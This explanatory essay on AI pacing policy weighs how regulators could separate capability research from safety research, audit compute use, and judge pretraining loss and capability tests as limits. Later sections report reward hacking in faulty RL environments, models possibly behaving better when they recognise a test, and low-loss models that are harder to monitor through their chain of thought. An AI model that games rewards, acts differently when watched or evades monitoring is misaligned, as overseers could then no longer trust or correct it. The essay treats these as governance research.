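Disclosure can also improve later decisions. In the illustration, a government that put the probability of loss of control at 50% would choose the research limit. If companies' reports then lowered its estimate to 20%, switching to the weight-release limit would reduce the expected harm from 60 to 42, provided the law allowed the switch.

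## Can capability research be separated from safety research and useful work?

A government that chose the research limit would have to tell capability research apart from everything else an AI company does with its chips. Supporters of measures such as SB 27's cap usually want the company to use the freed computing power for safety research or for customers, so a law would have to distinguish all three uses, even though many projects fit more than one.

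### How safety research led to ChatGPT

The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a way to teach goals that nobody can write down exactly. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, without a formula for a good backflip.

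In early 2022, OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, which followed instructions better and invented facts less often. Safety researchers had wanted these improvements, but they also made the model a much better product. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the additional training took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, using nearly the same method, and the race that followed brought enormous investment into capability research.

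A regulator who classed RLHF as safety research in 2017 would have exempted one of the methods that made language models commercially valuable, while one who classed it as capability research would have restricted a method that developers still use to make models refuse dangerous requests. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has defended the work partly by arguing that other people would soon have made models useful in similar ways. He may be right, but a regulator can't check what competitors would have done, let alone do so for every project.

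Other safety work has had smaller effects of the same kind. *Interpretability* research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Anthropic researchers found components inside language models that detect an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. By the end of 2022, a Stanford group had used tests based on that finding to help design a faster type of language model. In cybersecurity the overlap is almost complete, because a model that finds a flaw in a browser has done much of the work needed to repair or exploit it.

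### Safety scores that rise with capability

A regulator who can't classify research by looking at the work might instead count anything that improves a safety score as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how well such scores separate safety research from capability research. It combined the results of dozens of chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using a standard statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. It then calculated how strongly the results of each safety test correlated with that capability score.

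Scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A laboratory could therefore raise its score by training a generally better model and present the result as progress on safety. Tests of social bias were only weakly related to capability. More capable models did worse on safety in a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

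Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for *differential safety progress*, which means improving a model's safety more than its other properties. They add that a safety test can correlate weakly with capability and still be bad, and that a strong correlation doesn't discredit all the research behind a test. More capable models tend to score better on TruthfulQA, for example, but this doesn't mean every project on truthfulness makes models more capable. Even so, a law that rewarded companies for better safety scores would often reward capability research.

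### A definition that prefers to restrict too much

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate capability research from other work. It classifies what a company does with its computing power rather than the results. The definition has three aims. First, cutting the computing power spent on these activities should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should remain true even if companies rearrange or relabel their work. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to that progress.

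The simplest definition that meets all three aims is "everything an AI company does". Westover and Sheffield acknowledge this but favor a narrower one because it leaves companies some computing resources for safety research and lets them keep serving customers. Serving customers spreads power and shows the public what the models can do. They exclude some work from the definition, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If regulators found these exclusions too hard to judge, they could drop either or both and count that work as capability research.

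Westover and Sheffield do not think a perfect boundary is feasible, because too many activities are ambiguous. Their definition deliberately covers some harmless work so that it is harder to evade. They would much rather restrict that work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

This is a reasonable choice if the main worry is that capability research will continue under another name. But it can hurt safety research, because any work that the definition wrongly covers has to compete for the restricted computing. Suppose a company is allowed to spend up to 15% of its computing on capability research, and a safety project that needs 1% falls under the definition. To run that project, the company would have to give up a fifteenth of its capability research, and since its competitors may not do the same, it would probably cancel the project.

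### Three projects on either side of the line

AI companies routinely run projects of the following kinds, and Westover and Sheffield's principles give a fairly clear answer for two of them.

Using RLHF to train a new frontier model would almost certainly count as capability research. RLHF makes the model safer but also more useful, and a company could easily describe much of its ordinary product training as safety work.

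A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that scans conversations for dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It is about as clear an example of narrow safety work as any project could be, because it can stop the main model from answering without making that model more capable.

A test of hacking ability is harder to classify. Companies run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is, as OpenAI was doing when its models broke into Hugging Face. But hacking tasks that a computer can mark automatically are also good material for reinforcement learning, so a company could train its next model on them. An auditor would need to know what the company does with the tasks and results afterwards. If the auditor couldn't find out, the preference for false positives would put the test in the restricted category, even though many of the proposed safety laws require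 companies to run tests of this kind.

### Cheap experiments and expensive training

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. It hardly matters to them how the definition classifies such an activity.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing each took to develop. The computing required doubled every year among the improvements that used significant resources. But about half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap as low as the computing used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

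Suppose a law cuts a company's research computing by three quarters, but experiments that use little computing still make training three times as efficient each year. After about 15 months, the company could train a model as capable as it could have before the cut, even without adding chips.

Still, Barnett's finding is a stronger objection to limiting the computing used in single experiments than to limiting a company's total. The company still has to combine the ideas it developed with little computing, check that they work in large models and train the final product, and all of that takes a lot of computing.

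Lawmakers might avoid having to classify research by restricting only large training runs, which are relatively easy to recognise. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this would produce a *software overhang*, because researchers would keep improving their methods while their company waited for permission to train. A foreign government could steal the unused methods in the meantime, and capabilities could jump once permission came. If Lifland is right, a law meant to slow AI progress has to restrict research as well as training, so it still has to define research.

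### Auditing what the chips did

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team doing this research had never received that much. OpenAI had not published records of its computing use that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge.

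Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking such promises through *verified compute allocation disclosures*. A company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, how long it took, and which code, data or model it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and other work. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this category precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as no work outside the category can advance capabilities much.

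The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company before and after it shifts away from capability research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
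| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row also counts toward capabilities, so the actual capabilities totals are 66% and 20%. Safety research falls under "other research", along with any other work that has minimal effects on capabilities. In the example, it can therefore use at most 4% of the company's computing before the shift and 11% after it.

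Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of this computing had actually gone to capability research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% had, the figure would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

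Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to make their numbers look good. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and only real audits could confirm it.

An error of this size matters more when the limit is stricter. If it could put 6% of a company's total computing in the wrong category, it makes little difference for a company that openly uses 66% for capability research. But a company that reports 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap would allow. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety leave 5% for everything else, so a company could be using more than twice the permitted amount. The boundary therefore needs to be most accurate under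 the strictest limits, where companies also have the most to gain from disputing it.

In a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Lifland thinks nearly every form of pacing, including a deployment lag, needs records that show an auditor which models are running on which chips and for what purpose.

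Companies can start reporting how they use their computing before a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Voluntary reports are a good way to test definitions because critics can object to a category before any penalty depends on it.

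### When AI helps to build AI

A deployment lag forbids a new model from doing frontier research but allows it to do other work, so it also requires a way to distinguish the two. A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a similar distinction. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would count as recursive self-improvement if an engineer used a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. Without clear answers, Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

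Lorica, who considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, distinguishes a bounded improvement from an improvement to the process that generates further improvements. Fixing a fault in a program that loads training data is bounded because it only makes the training run faster. An agent that designs better ways to train research agents is improving the process itself. But many activities lie between these, and small bounded improvements add up. Suppose an agent makes a hundred small improvements to training efficiency, none of which looks recursive on its own. The company can then train a better agent sooner and give it the same job, which makes the whole sequence recursive.

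Leicht suggests a way around the definition. Ball has used "strong recursion" to mean AI progress that feeds on itself and whose pace humans no longer control. Leicht points out that an enforced speed limit on AI progress would in effect forbid this, however the company achieved it. Inspectors would have to measure how fast capabilities were growing instead of deciding what an agent was doing when it edited a file, but by the time they saw a jump, the company would already have the model.

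### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

No definition will remove all of the overlap, so it matters how much harm the remaining overlap does. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capability work, and expect companies to know far more about it than regulators do. To spare officials from classifying safety research, they would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 5% at first, on safety research that they publish. That would do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. If the published work was mostly about safety, the government could raise the minimum to around 25%.

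Requiring publication may exclude some of the best safety research. A company that has to reveal its code may keep its most advanced methods out of the experiments, which makes the results less relevant to its real models. Tan (2026) suspects that laboratories already have alignment research they can never publish because it is too closely related to their secret post-training methods. Lifland and colleagues would let auditors approve exceptions, but the auditors would then have to judge whether the unpublished part advanced capabilities, a judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

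Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine where the computing power for more safety research should come from. At full speed, the company in the model uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, so halving its share slows it by about 29%. The regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how late any level of capability may arrive.

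A regulator may have to fix the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, the regulator loses little by committing early as long as safety work does not also advance capabilities. If it does, the regulator gains much more from knowing the size of that effect in advance, because the effect changes how much delay and lost service each share would cause, and therefore which shares are acceptable.

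Gan's square-root rule can be combined with an assumption from the AI Futures Project. When Lifland and colleagues modelled a 25% safety share, they assumed that it would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research, or a fifth of the safety computing. Suppose this holds, and a law raises the safety share in Gan's example from 5% to 25%. The additional 20 percentage points can come from either of two places:

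| Source of the additional safety computing | Change in research speed if safety work does not advance capabilities | Change if a fifth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 23% slower | 17% slower |
| Customers | None | 4% faster |

In the last case, the share of computing that effectively advances capabilities rises from 51% to 55%, so a law that requires more safety research makes powerful models arrive slightly sooner. The law could still be worthwhile. In Gan's baseline, additional safety research that customers pay for, with more of it done early, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These gains depend on how productive safety research is, which requires the same kind of judgment as in Gan's paper on risk ceilings. If that research achieved very little, the law's main effect might be faster progress.

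Taking the computing from capability research avoids this perverse result and may also cost less than it sounds. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the less costly source once it uses more than about 64% of a company's computing. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### Removing dangerous biology from training data

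In at least one case, researchers have made a model safer with almost no loss of general ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered a model's training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and an automatic classifier to select which of those to remove, so most ordinary biology stayed in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

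They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect was also hard to reverse. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models.

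A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a question or connects the model to a search tool. The models tested were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

Filtering information about biological weapons out of a model's training data works because the danger lies largely in particular facts, which appear in particular documents. Removing hacking ability the same way would also remove much of what the model knows about programming. Deception and long-term planning depend on general skills that appear throughout human writing. Lawmakers who worry mainly about biological weapons can therefore separate the dangerous part of capability research from the rest more easily than those who worry about loss of control.

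Even this project would be hard to classify in a compute audit. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a central example of capability research, presumably because companies filter data mostly to make their models better. Their underlying test is whether work improves capabilities at all, and by that test the biology filter should be exempt. But a developer can apply the filter to a frontier model only by pretraining a new one, and any sensible definition would count that pretraining as capability research.

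### The pause on gain-of-function research

The American government has tried to restrict dangerous research before, in virology. *Gain-of-function* experiments give a virus new abilities, for example to learn which mutations would let it spread among people. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in new funding for some of these experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes a familiar conflict between the research's value for developing measures against disease and the danger that an altered virus could escape.

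The health department, HHS, applied the pause only to influenza, SARS and MERS projects that could reasonably be expected to make the virus more harmful or more contagious in mammals by the respiratory route. It judged projects by their expected effects rather than their purpose, so aiming to develop a vaccine did not exempt a project. An equivalent test for AI would have covered RLHF in 2017 if officials had foreseen its effect on capabilities.

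According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the government exempted work that studied or tested naturally occurring viruses from the pause, unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. Projects already under way had to stop if they were funded by federal contracts, while HHS asked those funded by grants to pause voluntarily.

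Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told the New York Times that the pause affected 21 ongoing projects, 10 of which later received exceptions (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Officials granted exceptions to projects they considered too important to stop, even if they weren't harmless, and so allowed nearly half of the projects their own definition covered. They could correct the definition in this way because 21 projects are few enough to examine one at a time. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

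The boundary was still open to dispute. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on the subject, and its *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a 2016 proposal by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses and test whether the resulting viruses could infect animal and human cells. NIH managers flagged the plan, but they and a review committee decided that the pause did not apply. NIH told Congress in 2021 that mice infected with one such virus in a later experiment had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that, and NIH said the viruses were far too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have led to it. The reviewers had to classify the experiments by predicting their results, and they relied heavily on the applicant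 to do so. AI regulators would often have to rely on developers in the same way, since a developer knows much more than a regulator about what an experiment is likely to achieve.

In other respects, virology was the easier case. The government funded the research and could withhold the money, whereas private companies fund most frontier AI work. Officials could define the restricted research by naming three kinds of virus and two dangerous properties. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous are a tiny part of medical research, so most virologists carried on as before. Making models more capable, however, is the main purpose of an AI company's research. The comparison holds best for narrow restrictions, such as one on models trained on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, where regulators could again name the material and review a small number of projects individually.

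## Does any measurement of a model track the danger it poses?

Regulators who can't reliably tell capability research from other work could instead measure the resulting models and restrict those past some level. Training compute was the first such measure, but it no longer ranks models well across companies or years. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a better one. METR, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic all published responses within two weeks.

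### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and a good model gives a high one to the token that actually follows. Developers check this on text that they kept out of the training data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

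Here N is the number of tokens the model has to predict, and p₁ is the probability it gave the first one. A prediction that is certain and correct adds nothing, because ln 1 is 0, and a confident mistake adds a lot.

Suppose two models are given the word "Water" and have to predict the rest of "Water boils at 100 degrees" one token at a time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Correct token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
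|---|---|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.15** | | **0.80** |

Part of Model B's advantage comes from predicting "100", which takes some knowledge of physics. A model can keep lowering its loss only by learning more of the facts and reasoning that texts depend on, so loss is evidence of general ability.

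*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Model A's perplexity is about 3.2, roughly the uncertainty of picking at random among three tokens, and Model B's is 2.2. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques for improving AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training better predictors. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code, although competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.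 The differences look small. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Loss has some advantages over other measures. Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and Understanding AI notes that a model can't legitimately score much above 93% because some of the questions contain errors. Loss can keep falling long after a model reaches that limit. Unlike training compute, it also reflects more efficient training methods. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, while there is still time to decide not to continue.

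Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. For example, they might agree not to train any model to a loss below 0.70 until monitoring software could catch nearly all sabotage attempts in a standard test.

Pachocki also names four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, their response for the AI Futures Project. The first is that losses are hard to compare between laboratories. Suppose another developer's software treats "100 degrees" as a single token. A model with the same expectations as Model A would give that token a probability of 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. It would make three predictions instead of four, so its loss would be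 1.54 instead of 1.15, though it would be no worse at predicting the sentence. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers also test on different texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

The second weakness is that loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can attack a power grid. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The third weakness is that loss leaves out all progress made after pretraining.

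The last weakness is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Even a perfect predictor could not guess every word of a new text, so the minimum is above zero. A further drop of 0.05 might be most of the improvement that remains or might matter little, depending on how close loss already is to that minimum.

### Did progress speed up sevenfold?

OpenAI's numbers also seemed to show pretraining loss starting to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

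The difference would matter to anyone setting a limit. OpenAI had an internal model with a loss of 0.732 in November. At the old rate, its models would take about 17 months to reach 0.70, but at the new rate, about two and a half months. Regulators who set a limit based on the older trend might have thought they had until 2028 to improve monitoring.

The jump may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had already built up. If so, much of the fall since February was catching up, and the rate should drop again. gw treats this as the default hypothesis rather than established fact. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement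 artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Measures of what finished models can do have not sped up in the same way. The usual one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in that period. Mowshowitz reads it as about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, almost three years earlier.

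METR has suggested one reason why the loss data break the trend in 2026 and the capability indices do not. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better does not necessarily gain as much from long reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that METR offers this only as a hypothesis. Regulators would have missed the 2024 acceleration if they had tracked only loss, and they may be missing another now if they track only the capability indices.

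### Similar losses, very different models

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's models show. The figures below are from Kaplan's post, as reported in a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds many private benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, they are not directly comparable with the public index.

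| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning explains most of the gap between the first three. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI made o1 and o3 by taking a pretrained model and training it much further with reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3. GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for Pachocki because a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) notes. A limit at 0.89 would block GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Anthropic's models have the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from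 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's newer data support loss as a measure more than his examples do. He gives both numbers for at least seven Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 or shortly before.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
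| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only one of the 21 possible pairs is out of order: the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Loss seems to rank models well when one company builds them within a few months, probably because the company trains them in similar ways after pretraining. It ranks them badly when post-training changes a lot, as it did between GPT-4o and o3, and even worse when the models come from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's text, more than three times Fable 5.2's loss on Anthropic's text, but the two are only three points apart on Anthropic's index.

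### How to look worse on purpose

Companies normally want to score well on tests, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to score badly, and Kaplan's second objection is that they could easily do so. A developer could adjust how training winds down, add a second objective alongside next-token prediction, or let its training data differ in format from the test text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, and customers never see the loss. A capability index is harder to lower, because the developer would have to make a worse product or lie about the results.

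Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite. In a subtler version, a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. That token alone would add about 0.13 to the loss, raising the loss of OpenAI's best internal model from 0.73 to about 0.86, only slightly below GPT-4.5's.

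They think auditors could probably catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Honest changes are harder to judge. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because the method works better, but its loss would then measure something slightly different, and nobody could say for certain whether the company was gaming the measurement.

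### Does a limit push developers toward something riskier?

Kaplan's third objection is the most serious because it implies that a limit might increase the danger. A company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on a smaller and cheaper pretrained model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to get a high score by any means that works. Anthropic has some evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

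Kaplan adds a comparison of four Claude models that went through post-training together. An automated audit scored how often they misbehaved, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. This suggests that better pretraining makes a model easier to align. But there were only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under test. The comparison also varies only the strength of pretraining, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it tests only half of the argument.

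OpenAI, however, worries that models become harder to monitor as their loss falls. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing anything out, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan concedes this, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. But he expects the models that do the monitoring to improve with pretraining too. He judges that restricting pretraining and leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk, though nobody has measured the two effects against each other.

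### Why some critics support the limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues share much of this criticism. They think a company may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They also expect a limit to create an overhang of unused training methods. They still support even a simple version of the limit, in which companies train no model to a lower loss for at least the next few months.

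Their main reason is that the limit would slow AI progress somewhat, and they consider slowing it so urgent that the exact trigger hardly matters. This also resolves two of Pachocki's own worries. Someone who wants to slow down now doesn't need to know when a danger will arrive, so it doesn't matter that loss may be a poor guide to the timing. They also expect people to notice flagrant gaming and amend the standard. Once companies have accepted one real limit, it might be easier to add others, including limits on progress after pretraining.

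They describe the missing gains from reinforcement learning as a gap in the proposal rather than a reason to reject it. That is reasonable only if the gap stays the same size. If Kaplan is right that companies would shift their effort into reinforcement learning, the limit would change how they build models as well as how fast, and the new method might be worse. People who doubt that AI progress needs to slow down immediately have even less reason to accept the limit, because the choice of trigger matters a lot to them.

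### Testing for the danger itself

Governments could instead test for the abilities that worry them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes tests that simulate a whole threat. To study biological weapons, a developer might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. The result could serve as the condition in an if-then commitment.

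A test like this can be far more precise than a limit on loss. A rule based on the biology test would allow a model that is brilliant at mathematics but gives novices no help with pathogens, while a loss limit would block the model and all its useful abilities.

The results can be hard to interpret, though. Suppose 2 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but in groups this small the difference could easily be luck. Larger trials are slow and expensive, and a company may have a new model before the trial ends.

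Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into giving a model good tools, prompts and supporting software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. A company that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to spend months on elicitation, but a determined attacker has good reason to do so. A poor result may therefore reflect either a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

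Even careful measurements of a model's ability can be far from accurate. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task a model can usually complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% under every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law applied at 40 hours, a model measured at 40 might really be at 17 or 92. If horizons double every four months, the law could apply almost five months too early or too late. Such errors hardly affect a chart of progress, but they can determine whether a particular model is legal.

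For strong models, the bigger problem is proving that an ability is absent. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by citing an upper limit on its risk. A test provides such a limit only if the model fails it, and the best models fail fewer and fewer tests. The essay suggests using unsolved research problems. These are harder, but a model that had solved a famous one would already be well past most proposed thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations in general are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

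These measurements all concern ability, which is most of what matters for misuse because the attacker supplies the intention. For loss of control, a regulator also needs to know what the model tends to do when nobody is checking. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. This problem affects a model's loss less, because a developer measures it before the model has learned to pursue goals, but loss doesn't show what the model will later tend to do. Neither approach can measure the risk of concentrated power, because that depends on who controls the model, which can differ even between identical models.

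### Combining several measures

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measurements. Developers would track a general capability index measured after training, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work people still oversee. Embedded evaluators could test new models during the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

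A combination of measures can be better than any one of them. Suppose that each of the four measures flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule restricts a model if | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen measure flags it | 80% | 20% |
| Any of the four flags it | 99.8% | 59% |
| At least two flag it | 97% | 18% |
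| At least three flag it | 82% | 3% |
| All four flag it | 41% | 0.2% |

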